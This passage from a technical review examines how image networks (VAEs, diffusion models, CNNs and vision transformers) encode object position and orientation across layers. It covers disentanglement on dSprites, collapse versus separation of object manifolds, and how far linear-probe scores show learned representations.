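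Similar waves appeared in a network that Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained on faces, and they attribute the waves to a built-in preference of such networks. All of these networks were U-Nets, convolutional networks that shrink an image to a coarse grid and enlarge it again. An, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers*, found the waves in standard U-Nets but not in a diffusion transformer, so the preference may be specific to the architecture, and the disc result may not apply to transformers. The patterns also don't show how the hidden layers encode position, because they describe only how the output depends on the pixels.

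### Autoencoders and dSprites

The diffusion models for the spots had the coordinates as inputs. An older line of work asks whether a network can discover them for itself. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that turns an image into a short list of noisy numbers, called latents, and a decoder that reconstructs the image from them. Its training loss is

$$\text{reconstruction error}+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big).$$

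The second term measures how far the latents $z$ for an image $x$ depart from a standard bell curve, and penalizing this departure limits how much information they can carry. An ordinary VAE has $\beta=1$, and a β-VAE uses a larger value to strengthen the penalty.

*Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) describes a test on 737,280 images of a heart, an oval and a square, a set now known as dSprites. The images show each shape in every combination of 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, 6 sizes and 40 angles. After training, three latents separately tracked horizontal position, vertical position and size. Two more responded to rotation and seemed to encode the cosine and sine of the angle. Two is the fewest numbers that can represent a full turn continuously.

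Of the three shapes, only the heart allows such a code. A square looks the same after a quarter turn and an oval after half a turn, so their images do not determine the cosine and sine of the angle. An encoder therefore cannot represent rotation in the same way for all three shapes, although it can do so for position.

Position also matters more to the loss. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) limited how much information a model could use to generate dSprites images. With less than 5 nats (about 7 bits), the model encoded only position. It added size at 7.3 nats, shape at 15.4 and rotation at 23.8. We would expect this order from pixel errors. A square drawn one width away from its true position covers none of the correct area, while a square drawn in the right place but 45 degrees off, the worst possible error in angle, still covers 83 percent of it.

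It is less clear why the position latents lined up with the horizontal and vertical axes. Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues showed in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) that rotating the latent axes leaves the β-VAE's objective unchanged if the prior is the usual Gaussian, which is the same in every direction. Diagonal axes would therefore do equally well, consistent with the theorem by Locatello and colleagues. Something else must favour horizontal and vertical axes, perhaps the square grid of positions in dSprites.

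Networks separate harder factors less often. *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* (2020) trained 130 β-VAEs on images that varied in rotation and lighting. Even in the models that scored best on a standard measure of disentanglement, every latent responded to both factors.

### Why a separate rotation code breaks

Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Deny (2021), in *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators*, found the same contrast with handwritten digits. Changing one latent mostly rotated the digit in VAEs trained only on rotated 4s, but rotation was spread across many latents when they trained on all ten digits.

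Giving the network the rotation angle did not solve the problem. Researchers trained an autoencoder on pairs of images and represented each known rotation by rotating the first two latents and leaving the others unchanged. This worked for some digits but not for others. On 2,000 simple shapes, the autoencoder often output a generic shape instead of the original.

In their explanation, complete separation would require two latents to encode only the angle, while the others encode the shape and stay fixed as it turns. Every shape would then have to trace the same circle in the two angle latents. But a plain disc looks the same at every angle, so the encoder receives only one image of it and cannot map that image to a whole circle.

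The difficulty remains even for shapes that are only almost symmetric. If an equilateral triangle with a tiny dent in one corner turns by 120 degrees, the new image is almost identical to the old one, because only the dent has moved. But on an angle circle of radius 1, the codes for the two images must be 1.73 apart. As the dent shrinks, the difference between the images goes to zero while the distance between their codes stays the same, so the encoder's output has to jump. Standard neural networks compute continuous functions, so they can only approximate such a jump with a very steep slope.

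Bouchacourt and colleagues proved that no continuous encoder can achieve this separation for every possible image, for a broad family of transformations that includes shifts and rotations. The theorem gives no bound on how good an approximation can be. It also requires symmetric or nearly symmetric images, which may be why a single digit without symmetry caused so little trouble. The problem doesn't arise for position in dSprites, because the shapes stay inside the frame and every shift within it changes the picture.

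The proposed remedy stores angle and shape in the same latents instead of giving the angle its own. The code consists of blocks with one number for each step of a full turn. Rotating the image by one step shifts the numbers in each block by one place, with the last moving to the front, so the code is equivariant. For a triangle, the pattern within each block repeats three times, so a third of a turn brings back the same numbers and the encoder can be continuous. An encoder with a single linear layer learned this code for rotations in the picture plane, horizontal and vertical shifts, and combinations of these. The method needs pairs of images for training and a fixed number of steps per turn, and it does not cover turning a solid object in depth.

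### Newer measurements

Most work on dSprites scored how well individual latents matched individual factors. Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, instead measured the shape of the manifold at every layer of a β-VAE. They redrew dSprites with smoother edges and much finer steps in position, size and angle, so that they could calculate derivatives from neighbouring images and use them to estimate curvature and reach. Reach is the largest distance such that every point closer than that to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. It is small when the manifold bends sharply or nearly touches itself.

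In deeper layers, curvature rose and reach fell, and the manifolds of different shapes were further apart nearer the latents. The measured type of curvature is zero on any surface that can be flattened without stretching, so the rise suggests that the network moves away from an isometry with the factors, even though its training images came from a regular grid of them. The method handles only about four or five factors, and very fine steps cause errors when the pixels are too coarse to show the change.

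More data reduced the β-VAE's largest reconstruction errors only slowly. Koulakis and Seibold found that, with four factors, the error fell at best roughly as the inverse fourth root of the number of images, so halving it would take at least about 16 times as many.

Knowing the manifold can also improve training. In *Training Image Derivatives*, Avrutskiy (2023) trained networks to locate the corners of a cube from 41 by 41 pixel images, with all six position and rotation parameters varying over a limited range. Training the networks to match both the corners' locations and how those locations change with each parameter cut the error about fivefold. But a disturbance averaging about 0.05 percent of full brightness per pixel could undo most of the gain, so accuracy on the manifold did not guarantee accuracy on images just off it.

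Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained a diffusion transformer to draw objects at requested positions and angles. For circles, the training positions were about 1.2 pixels apart within a central square. The model placed 97 percent of circles correctly at positions between the training ones, but only 30 percent at positions 4 or more pixels outside the square. The high score is consistent with the earlier failure to interpolate, because Liang and colleagues had left a wider gap in the training positions by removing a band six pixels wide.

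For rotation, the training set contained arrows at every angle from 45 to 315 degrees, and the test set covered the missing quarter turn. Average accuracy was 68 percent when the network received the requested angle as its sine and cosine, but only 27 and 38 percent with two standard encodings of the angle as a single number. The sine and cosine result depended heavily on the random start. Four of ten runs had average errors below 2 degrees, while three had errors above 30. Even with sine and cosine, a U-Net did no better than drawing the nearest angle from its training set.

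When a model that drew objects at requested positions and angles was asked for a position outside its training range, its accuracy on familiar angles fell from 100 to 54 percent. Asking for an unfamiliar angle did not affect position. The drop may reflect a shared code for position and angle, or it may have a simpler cause, since the models sometimes drew broken or multiple objects at unfamiliar positions. A broken object has no clear angle to measure.

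Sethi and colleagues also gave similar requests to eight pretrained text-to-image models, and none reliably drew objects at the requested size. The researchers did not choose those models' training images, so they cannot tell whether a failure comes from missing examples, from how the model processes the request or from the network itself. Natural images also vary in many more ways than images of a spot or an arrow, so we cannot predict from the small experiments which kind of code for position and angle a large network will form.

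## What successive layers do to position and orientation

Training a network to name objects seems to favor discarding position and pose, because the correct answer is "mug" wherever the mug stands and whichever way its handle points. Each layer could remove a little of this variation until every picture of the mug produced the same activation.

A network can give the same answer for every view of an object even if its hidden layers retain the object's pose. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, calculates scores for 1,000 categories as weighted sums of the 4,096 numbers in its last hidden layer. The activation can therefore move in at least 3,096 independent directions without changing any score, and the network could represent pose in those directions.

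### Collapse and separation

Suppose that the activation for a turning mug traces a circle, and that other objects trace circles with different centres. On the collapse hypothesis, each circle shrinks from layer to layer until it is close to a single point. On the separation hypothesis, the circles remain, and later layers rearrange them until a flat boundary can separate the circles of different objects. DiCarlo and Cox's account of untangling in the visual cortex is a version of the separation hypothesis.

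For a linear probe, a circle's size matters only relative to other variation in the same plane. Suppose unrelated variation has a standard deviation of 0.1 in both directions of the plane. If the circle has a radius of 1, a linear probe for the sine and cosine of the angle can reach an R² of 0.98. At a radius of 0.1, the best possible R² is 0.33. Without the unrelated variation, it would be 1 at either radius. A layer can therefore shrink a manifold a great deal without noticeably lowering a probe's R².

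### Views from a turntable

Bakry, Elhoseiny and colleagues (2015), in *Digging Deep into the Layers of CNNs*, tested both hypotheses on AlexNet. They used photographs of tabletop objects on a turntable, taken from three heights. They kept 34 of the 51 categories, leaving out those such as plain balls and oranges, whose views look too much alike to have a distinct pose. For each object and layer, they measured the loop of activations in several ways, including:

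- **Spread** is the sum of the loop's singular values, which measure how far it extends along each of its principal directions.
- **Effective dimension** is the number of singular values, starting with the largest, that make up 90 percent of that sum.
- **Alignment** compares the similarities between neighbouring views with those between points on a perfect circle. A value of 1 is an exact match.

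Spread fell almost steadily with depth. The effective dimension changed little in the early layers and dropped sharply in the last three, which are fully connected. Alignment was highest at the last pooling layer, just before those three, and fell to about 0.78 at the output. These results favour collapse in the final layers, although spread is weak evidence because halving every activation in a layer halves the spread without changing the loop's shape.

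The team also tested how well they could read category and pose from each layer, using objects and a camera height they had kept out of training. A linear classifier's category accuracy rose with depth, to about 90 percent at the first fully connected layer. Kernel regression, a nonlinear method, predicted pose best around the middle of the network, but its accuracy was still about 63 percent in the two fully connected layers before the output. Bakry and colleagues concluded that AlexNet separates the loops while largely preserving them, and that only the output layer enforces invariance.

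The 63 percent score may be only modestly above chance. A common rule for scoring angles gives 100 percent for the exact angle, 0 for the opposite one and a proportional score in between. Under this rule, random guesses average 50 percent, and a score of 63 percent means an average error of 67 degrees. If the figure follows this rule, the layers before the output retain only a rough indication of pose. But the test also requires the layers to encode pose similarly in objects the regression has not seen, so a low score could mean that each object's loop is intact but oriented differently from the others.

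The team then retrained one copy of the network to predict the category of these objects and another to predict their pose. Category training reduced the output layer's effective dimension to 1 and its alignment to about 0.65, while pose training raised the alignment to nearly 0.9. But category training slightly improved pose estimates from the last pooling layer and the two fully connected layers after it, which suggests that it does not work by erasing pose throughout the network.

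### Position that becomes easier to read

In the lecture *Deep CNNs and the Ventral Visual Stream*, Yamins (2025) presents stronger evidence against collapse from a 2016 experiment with Hong, Majaj and DiCarlo. They placed three-dimensional objects at random positions, sizes and angles in front of unrelated photographs. They fitted linear readouts to recordings from monkeys' visual cortex and to a six-layer convolutional network trained only to categorise objects.

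In the network, horizontal position, size and rotation all became easier to read out from each layer to the next. The readout of position also improved during training, along with categorisation, although the training did not reward accuracy on position. The monkeys' brains showed the same trend, with the inferior temporal cortex giving better readouts than the earlier area V4 for every property the team measured. Extrapolating from its recordings, the team estimated that a readout would need about 770 sites in the inferior temporal cortex to match people at naming categories, and about 1,400 to match them at judging horizontal position.

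Later layers receive the image only through earlier ones, so they cannot contain more information about it. They can make position and orientation easier to read out, but how much this is needed depends on the picture. When the team showed simple striped patches on a plain background, a model of V1, the first visual area of the cortex, gave better readouts of position and orientation than V4 or the inferior temporal cortex did, the reverse of the order for cluttered scenes. As with the disc on a black background, a weighted sum of early responses is enough when nothing else in the picture varies. In cluttered scenes, later layers give better readouts, probably because they respond to the object more than to its surroundings.

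This may also explain why pose became harder to read from the later layers of AlexNet but easier to read from those of Hong and colleagues' network. Bakry's objects stood on a turntable, so there was little clutter to interfere with the early layers. AlexNet's last layer also contains only category scores, whereas Hong and colleagues read position from the top hidden layer.

### How many objects a layer can separate

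A theory of manifold capacity shows how much a network would gain by discarding position, which neither experiment does. *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (Chung, 2017) developed the theory for manifolds of many shapes, building on older results about single points.

A layer's capacity, $\alpha_c$, is the number of objects it can separate per unit. Each object has its own manifold of activations and is randomly given one of two labels. The layer separates the objects if a flat boundary can put all the views of every object on the correct side. For a large layer with $N$ units and $P$ objects, such a boundary almost always exists when $P$ is below $\alpha_c N$ and almost never exists when $P$ is above it, with an abrupt change between the two.

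If every object has collapsed to a point, the capacity is 2. At the other extreme, each object could fill an endless flat space of $D$ dimensions, with its directions chosen at random. The boundary then has to run parallel to all $D$ directions, or it would cut through the object somewhere. Each direction uses up one of the $N$ dimensions available for placing the boundary, and the object's label uses up half of one on average, which is why points have a capacity of 2. The capacity is therefore

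$$\alpha_c=\frac{1}{D+\tfrac12}.$$

A layer with 4,000 units could separate 8,000 objects as points. If each object instead kept its own full plane for horizontal and vertical position, the layer could separate 1,600, a fifth as many but still more than the 1,000 categories AlexNet distinguishes. The reduction almost disappears if all objects use the same plane for position. The boundary then has to be parallel to only two directions in total, which leaves 3,998 dimensions and a limit of 7,996 objects. Good classification therefore doesn't require collapsing each object to a point, especially if objects share a code for position.

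Real manifolds are larger than points but, unlike planes, finite in extent. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) summarises each one by a radius and a dimension. For any set of labels, the position of the best boundary depends on at most one point per manifold, called its anchor point, which changes when the labels or the other manifolds change. The radius measures how widely a manifold's anchor points spread, relative to the average distance between the centres of different manifolds. The dimension measures how many directions they spread in. A ball with the same radius and dimension has nearly the same capacity as the manifold.

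For photographs from 50 categories at a time, the manifolds' average dimension fell from above 80 in AlexNet's early layers to about 20 in its last hidden layer, and their average radius fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. Capacity started at the level found for randomly grouped images and ended about ten times higher. An untrained AlexNet showed little improvement, so the change came mostly from training. However, each manifold contained photographs of many different animals or objects, so these measurements do not separate the effects of position or pose from other differences between the photographs.

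Cohen and colleagues made manifolds by shifting or shearing individual pictures in small steps. For the largest shifts, capacity rose almost a hundredfold from the pixels to the last hidden layer. The dimension of the shift manifolds dropped sharply from the pixels to the first convolutional layer, while their radius fell only modestly through the network.

A smaller radius can result from separation as well as collapse. The radius is relative to the distance between centres, so it falls if the manifolds keep their size and move further apart. The dimension can also fall without any loss of position, for example if a place code is replaced by a code that stores the two coordinates as values. With 100 non-overlapping positions, the place code spreads over 99 dimensions, while the coordinate code needs only two.

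Cohen and colleagues found that the directions in which different objects' manifolds extend became less aligned after the first layers. So AlexNet doesn't seem to move towards a single plane for position that all objects share, although such a plane would make position easier to preserve. Cohen and colleagues did not test whether position or pose remained readable.

### Curvature

Kaufman and Azencot (2023), in *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds*, found that manifold curvature rises with depth, whereas it should fall if later layers flatten manifolds as well as separating them.

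Near an image, a manifold is close to its tangent plane, and the gap between them grows roughly as the square of the distance from the image. The principal curvatures measure how strongly the manifold bends away from the plane. A circle of radius $r$ has a curvature of $1/r$. A manifold with $d$ dimensions in a layer with $D$ units can bend in $D-d$ directions perpendicular to its tangent plane, and it has $d$ principal curvatures for each. Kaufman and Azencot averaged the absolute values of all these curvatures.

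For ResNet18, a convolutional classifier trained on small photographs in ten categories, this average curvature was 0.00016 for the pixels and 3.0 at the output. It rose mostly in two steps, just after the pixels and at the output, with values around 0.1 in between. Six networks trained on two sets of photographs all showed this pattern. In untrained networks of the VGG family, curvature instead fell to almost zero in the last layers.

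These results provide little evidence about position or pose, because no object moved or turned. To find the shape of the manifold around a photograph, Kaufman and Azencot made 1,024 slightly altered copies of it by removing different combinations of its finest details. They considered using shifts and rotations, but these would have covered only one aspect of the manifold.

Curvature also depends on scale. Shrinking a loop to a tenth of its size multiplies its curvature by ten, so the jump at the output could be a sign of collapse. The number of units also matters, because a bend in one direction has far more weight in the average at ResNet18's output, which has ten units, than at its last hidden layer, which has 512. Untrained networks of the same widths did not show the jump, so width can't fully explain it, but differences in width make the values for different layers hard to compare.

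### Orientation in vision transformers

Many recent image models are vision transformers, which cut the image into small squares and keep a patch token for each. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) measured how several families of these transformers represent orientation at nine depths. Their test images were gratings, which are sets of parallel stripes that fade out towards the edges. They combined 36 orientations, five stripe widths and four placements of the stripes, giving 720 images. Stripes look the same after half a turn, so the angle $\theta$ runs only from 0 to 180 degrees.

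The team averaged the patch tokens for each image and calculated two scores:

- The **representational similarity score** compares every pair of images. It is the correlation between how different their activations are, measured as 1 minus their cosine similarity, and how far apart their orientations are.
- **Decodability** is the R² of a linear probe for $\cos 2\theta$ and $\sin 2\theta$, which repeat every half-turn, on gratings left out of the fitting.

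The similarity score usually rose with depth and then fell, but this pattern depended heavily on how the model was trained. In the DINO models, which learn from unlabelled images, the score stayed high until about 60 percent of the way through the network. In AIMv2, trained to predict the next piece of its input, it had already collapsed 10 percent of the way through. In MAE, trained to fill in hidden patches, it was still rising at the last layer. Decodability was above 95 percent in every model, at every layer the team probed.

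Both results can hold in the same layer. Suppose changing the orientation moves the activation around a circle of radius 1, while changing the stripe width moves it by 10 in a direction perpendicular to the circle's plane. The distances between activations then mostly reflect stripe width, so the similarity score is low. A linear probe can give that direction zero weight and recover the orientation exactly.

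The DeiT III result is the most relevant to the collapse hypothesis because that model was trained only to name objects. The other models were trained for different tasks, so there was less reason to expect them to discard orientation. Orientation stayed readable at every depth of DeiT III, which rules out complete collapse for these images.

The test was fairly easy, though. Each grating appeared alone, and the probe's training set could include the same orientation with other stripe widths and placements. The probe had to generalise across those differences, but not to new angles or to objects in photographs.

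Mohan and colleagues also followed one transformer, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, through its training. Early and middle layers gained units that responded selectively to orientation. Deep layers lost such units, although a probe can still recover orientation from those layers.

### The position of a patch and the position of an object

A vision transformer processes its patches as a set, so it needs a signal for each patch's position. Most vision transformers add a learned vector to each token, with a different vector for each position in the grid. Researchers have measured how this signal changes with depth, but a patch's position in the grid is different from an object's position in the image.

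In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a version of DINOv2 that divides an image into 256 patches and represents each as a token of 768 numbers. Information about a patch's position took up fewer dimensions with depth, falling to about two in the later layers. Two dimensions are enough to encode a row and a column, so this compression doesn't have to lose the layout. Hinton and his collaborators expected a similar change in higher layers, from place-coding to rate-coding, but for objects. When Fel's team removed the position signal, the tokens from one image still formed a smooth, low-dimensional cloud, so something besides grid position gives the cloud its structure.

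*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) separates position from content by averaging. If $a_p(x)$ is the token at place $p$ for image $x$, then

$$a_p(x)=\mu+\pi_p+c_p(x).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average token over all images and places, and $\pi_p$ is the average token at place $p$ minus $\mu$. The remainder, $c_p(x)$, is the content. The comparison used 5,000 photographs and two 12-block transformers, DINOv2 and one trained to name objects.

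In both models, linear probes identified a patch's position almost perfectly in the early layers but with only about 20 percent accuracy at the end. In DINOv2, accuracy stayed high through more layers, and the intermediate layers preserved the two-dimensional layout of the patches. In the model trained to name objects, the layout had become nearly one-dimensional by the middle of the network. This looks like partial collapse, but 20 percent is well above chance, since guessing even the row alone, out of 14, would succeed only 7 percent of the time.

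As a check, the researchers also fitted probes to the content alone, and these did no better than chance. This result is almost inevitable, because subtracting the average at each place leaves content that averages zero everywhere, so a weighted sum can't consistently tell places apart. A nonlinear method might still be able to. For example, if the tops of photographs often show plain sky, content could vary less there than at the bottom.

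The position term $\pi_p$ is the same for every image, so it cannot indicate where the mug is in a particular photograph. That information is in the content, specifically in which tokens respond to the mug. If the mug moves two patches to the right, the mug-like content moves two tokens to the right. A model could therefore lose its code for patch position and still represent where the mug is. It could also encode patch position perfectly without ever detecting a mug.

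A layer can combine the two by weighting each $\pi_p$ by how mug-like the content at $p$ is and adding the results, which gives a code for the mug's position. Attention, the operation by which transformer tokens exchange information, can compute weighted sums of this kind. In a plain average over all the tokens, the $\pi_p$ cancel because they add up to zero across the grid. If an object's position can be read from such an average, the information must come from the content.

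Attention in both transformers depended mostly on matching content with content, and next most on matching content with position. Matching content with position had a larger share in DINOv2 than in the model trained to name objects. This shows that a patch's content and position can jointly affect attention, but not that either model uses them to locate objects.

### Which hypothesis the measurements support

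| Measurement | Change with depth | Hypothesis it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Size and dimension of turntable loops, Bakry and colleagues | Lowest at the output | Partial collapse in the last layers |
| Pose read from turntable views, Bakry and colleagues | Declines after the middle, but remains above the output | Separation, with some loss |
| Position, size and rotation read from cluttered scenes, Yamins | Rises up to the last hidden layer | Separation |
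| Manifold radius, dimension and capacity, Cohen and colleagues | Radius and dimension fall overall, capacity rises | Compatible with either |
| Curvature, Kaufman and Azencot | Rises, mostly in two steps | Neither, since no object moved |
| Grating orientation read by a probe, Mohan and colleagues | Above 95 percent throughout | Rules out complete collapse |
| Similarity score for gratings, Mohan and colleagues | Usually rises, then falls | Loss of prominence, not of information |
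| Patch position read by a probe, *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* | Falls from near-perfect to about 20 percent | Partial collapse for patches, no evidence about objects |

Position and orientation can still be read from the hidden layers, even in networks trained only to name objects, so separation describes those layers better than complete collapse does. The output layer of a classifier comes much closer to collapse. Both sets of results are compatible with partial shrinkage. A clearer test would follow the same moving objects through every layer of one network and compare the size of each object's manifold with the unrelated variation in the same directions.

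## Reading object position with linear probes

Much of the evidence that hidden layers preserve position and orientation comes from linear probes. A high probe score shows that some weighted sum of a layer's activations tracks the object's position, but position may still account for only a small part of the variation in those activations. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) measured how large that part is, using scenes in which they set every object's position.

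### Six objects in two drawing styles

The test set, SVG-World, consists of cartoon scenes with four people and two animals. Twenty numbers determine each scene: a horizontal position and a depth for every person and animal, and a facing direction and a skin colour for each person. A program draws each scene in two styles, AquaWorld and WestWorld, with the same layout. The animals are a dolphin and a turtle in AquaWorld, and a brown horse and a white horse in WestWorld. Each style has 10,000 images.

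The team ran these images through DINOv3 and recorded its CLS token, an extra token of 768 numbers that summarises the whole image. They fitted linear probes on half of the images and tested them on the other half. The probes recovered the 12 position values with a mean R² of 0.88. Probes fitted on the average of the patch tokens reached a mean R² of 0.82. They did better than the CLS probes for the small animals (0.91 versus 0.87) and worse for the people (0.77 versus 0.89). Both sets of probes read an object's position, unlike those in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026), which read a patch's own place in the grid.

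Each object in SVG-World stays in its own lane, so a probe doesn't have to distinguish between objects. An earlier test set without lanes showed two cartoon faces anywhere in the frame, and the probes had to predict the properties of the left and right faces separately. R² did not exceed about 0.45 for any property. If an activation stored only the average height of the two faces, a probe could predict the left face's height with an R² of 0.5. The result is therefore no evidence that a linear probe can match each height to its face.

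### Untrained networks and raw pixels

An R² of 0.88 seems to show that DINOv3 learned to represent position, but a layer with random weights also allows an accurate linear readout if it is wide enough. Suppose that position equals a weighted average over the responses of every unit that a random draw could produce, which is possible for many smooth functions of the image. A layer of $d$ random units is a sample of $d$ of those responses. The average over the sample approaches the true value as the sample grows, just as a larger poll gets closer to the opinion of the whole population. For $k$ position values, the expected squared error is at most

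$$\frac{k\,K^2B^2}{d},$$

where $K$ is the largest output a unit can have and $B$ measures how complicated the function from image to position is. Doubling the width halves this limit. In a simulation with only two coordinates, about 100 random units were enough for an R² close to 1.

The formula doesn't give the layer width needed for real images, so Kutluozen and colleagues tested a copy of DINOv3 with random weights. Its mean R² on SVG-World was 0.33, compared with 0.88 for the trained network. But much of the gap came from the fitting method. The team used ridge regression, which penalises large weights in the probe. The untrained network's activations had 14 to 29 times less variance, so its probe needed weights about four to five times as large to produce the same output. The penalty therefore weakened that probe much more. When the team tuned the penalty separately for each network,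 the untrained one reached 0.66 and the trained one 0.91.

Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, found a smaller effect of this kind in a model of a simple maze. Probes for an agent's position gave R² values between 0.93 and 0.997 for the same networks, depending on the procedure. Under a single procedure, the values differed by only 0.0006.

A probe on raw pixels did even better than one on DINOv3, with an R² of 0.995 on SVG-World images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. An untrained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, scored 0.95, slightly above the trained version's 0.93. The scenes are more complex than a disc on a black background, but because each object has its own lane, a weighted sum of pixels can easily give its position. Probes that read the camera's direction, or positions from a robot policy's activations, also need baselines such as raw pixels and untrained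 networks.

### How much of the activation position explains

Kutluozen and colleagues also ran the prediction in reverse, from the 12 positions $z$ to the whole activation $a$, and calculated

$$R^2_{\text{rev}}=1-\frac{\mathbb E\,\|a-Wz-\mu\|^2}{\mathbb E\,\|a-\bar a\|^2},$$

where $W$ and $\mu$ are the best-fitting weights and constant, and $\bar a$ is the average activation. This is the share of the activation's variance that is a linear function of position. Muzellec and Kar introduced the measure in *Reverse Predictivity* (2025) to compare networks with brains. Networks that predicted about half of the variance in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex often had units that the cortex's responses could not predict. Between two monkeys, prediction worked equally well in both directions.

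The forward and reverse scores can differ greatly. Suppose 12 of an activation's 768 numbers are the 12 positions, and the other 756 have the same variance but are unrelated to position. A linear probe then has an R² of 1, yet position explains only 12/768, or 1.6 percent, of the activation's variance.

For DINOv3's CLS token, the reverse score was 0.18, compared with 0.02 for the untrained copy. The maximum is usually below 1, because a linear function of 12 numbers can vary in at most 12 directions. If $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots\ge\lambda_d$ are the variances along the activation's principal components, the reverse score for $r$ independent factors cannot exceed

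$$C_r=\frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_r}{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_d}.$$

In AquaWorld, this ceiling was 0.61 for DINOv3, and the reverse score was 0.21. Position therefore took up 35 percent of its maximum possible share, compared with 5 percent in the untrained network.

The team showed in a simulation that penalizing large weights during training can raise this share. They trained a small network to report two coordinates from a scrambled input. The coordinates explained 99 percent of the variance in its activations with the penalty and 78 percent without it, although a probe read them perfectly in both cases. The penalty probably has this effect because reading a coordinate from a direction with little variance requires large weights. DINOv3's training has no comparable pressure towards any particular set of factors.

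The table compares several networks on SVG-World, with tuned penalties and averages over the two styles.

| | Position read from the activation (R²) | Activation explained by position | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 | 0.257 | 38% |
| DINOv3, medium | 0.91 | 0.188 | 31% |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 | 0.169 | 26% |
| DeiT, trained to name objects | 0.89 | 0.186 | 27% |
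| CLIP | 0.87 | 0.174 | 27% |
| DINOv3, medium, untrained | 0.66 | 0.023 | 4% |
| Raw pixels | 0.995 | 0.166 | 42% |

Linear probes read position more accurately from larger DINOv3 models, but position explained a smaller share of the variance in those models' representations. The large model's CLS token has 1,024 dimensions, compared with 384 for the small model, and the extra dimensions may encode other properties of the scene. The DeiT result is further evidence against complete collapse in networks trained only to name objects, although an untrained DeiT already scored 0.55 on the forward probe.

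The last row makes the comparison with untrained networks less impressive. Position explains about as much of the variance in the pixels as in the medium DINOv3's CLS token, and it accounts for a larger share of the ceiling in the pixels. Random weights seem to scramble most of the picture's layout, so training may restore a share of position-explained variance that the pixels already had.

### Leading directions

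An 18 percent share could be spread thinly over hundreds of directions or concentrated in a few. To find out, Kutluozen and colleagues took the $r$ leading principal components $c_1,\dots,c_r$ of the activation, with $r=12$ for the 12 positions. They averaged the share of each component that position explains:

$$\text{SC}=\frac1r\sum_{i=1}^{r}R^2(c_i\mid z).$$

This spectral concentration, which gives every component equal weight regardless of its variance, was 0.26 for DINOv3 and 0.03 for the untrained copy. In AquaWorld, 90 percent of the variance that position could explain was in the first 17 components for DINOv3 and the first 55 to 59 for the untrained networks. So the position information that DINOv3 encodes linearly is mostly in its leading components, but a linear function of position does not explain most of the variation in those components.

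A high spectral concentration doesn't prove that a network learned anything. In the simulation with two coordinates, an untrained network with 1,024 units scored 0.71.

### Moving a probe to another drawing style

If DINOv3 encodes position in the same way for a dolphin and a horse, a probe fitted in AquaWorld should also work in WestWorld. The team tested this in both directions. Each probe took the average of the patch tokens as input, after the team had subtracted each style's mean activation. They scored the probes by correlation because the two styles produce activations on different scales, which makes raw R² meaningless.

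Within one style, the correlation between predicted and true positions averaged 0.91 for the trained network and 0.51 for the untrained one. Across styles, the averages fell to 0.65 and 0.23. Kutluozen and colleagues consider the cross-style result their strongest evidence of learned structure, because the gap between the networks stayed at about 0.4. Animal positions transferred best, with an average correlation of about 0.76 for the trained network and near zero for the untrained one.

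However, the trained probes lost much of their accuracy. At a correlation of 0.65, even a perfectly rescaled prediction explains only about 42 percent of the variance, compared with 83 percent at 0.91. With tuned penalties, the correlations across styles were 0.57 and 0.15. For CLS tokens, rescaling the predictions using half of the images in the new style gave an R² of 0.16 for transfer in one direction and 0.31 in the other. The directions that encode position are therefore only partly the same in the two styles.

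The test also doesn't reliably separate trained networks from untrained ones. CLIP's correlation across styles was 0.34, compared with 0.31 for an untrained copy. The untrained ResNet-50 transferred better than the trained one, at 0.46 versus 0.27.

### Single objects on plain backgrounds

On three standard sets of synthetic images, untrained copies of DINOv3 often had higher reverse scores than DINOv3 itself. The factors in these sets include size, orientation and colour as well as position. Each cell gives the result for DINOv3 first and for the untrained copies second.

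| | Factors read from the activation (R²) | Activation explained by the factors | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 11% / 74% |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 15% / 72% |
| MPI3D | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 53% / 42% |

The low R² on dSprites is partly unavoidable, given the symmetry of its squares and ovals.

When images show one object on a plain background, a few simple factors account for most of the differences between them. These factors explain 84 percent of the variance in the raw pixels of 3D Shapes, whereas position explains 17 percent in SVG-World. An untrained network that stays close to its input can keep this high share of explained variance, so Kutluozen and colleagues treat their tests as necessary conditions. A low score rules out a code in which the chosen factors linearly explain most of the variance, but a high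 score doesn't show that training created one.

The reverse score also depends on how the factors are encoded. On 3D Shapes, DINOv3 scored 0.56 below the untrained network when each cyclic factor was encoded as a sine and a cosine, but 0.08 above it when each factor was a single number. CLIP scored higher than its untrained copies on dSprites but far lower on 3D Shapes.

### Curved codes score low

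The tests are linear, so they can give a low score to a network that encodes a factor faithfully on a curved manifold, as Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge. For example, suppose a layer encodes only one coordinate, using a place code of 100 units that don't overlap. A linear probe recovers the coordinate exactly, but a linear function of the coordinate explains only 1/99 (about 1 percent) of the variance in the layer's activity.

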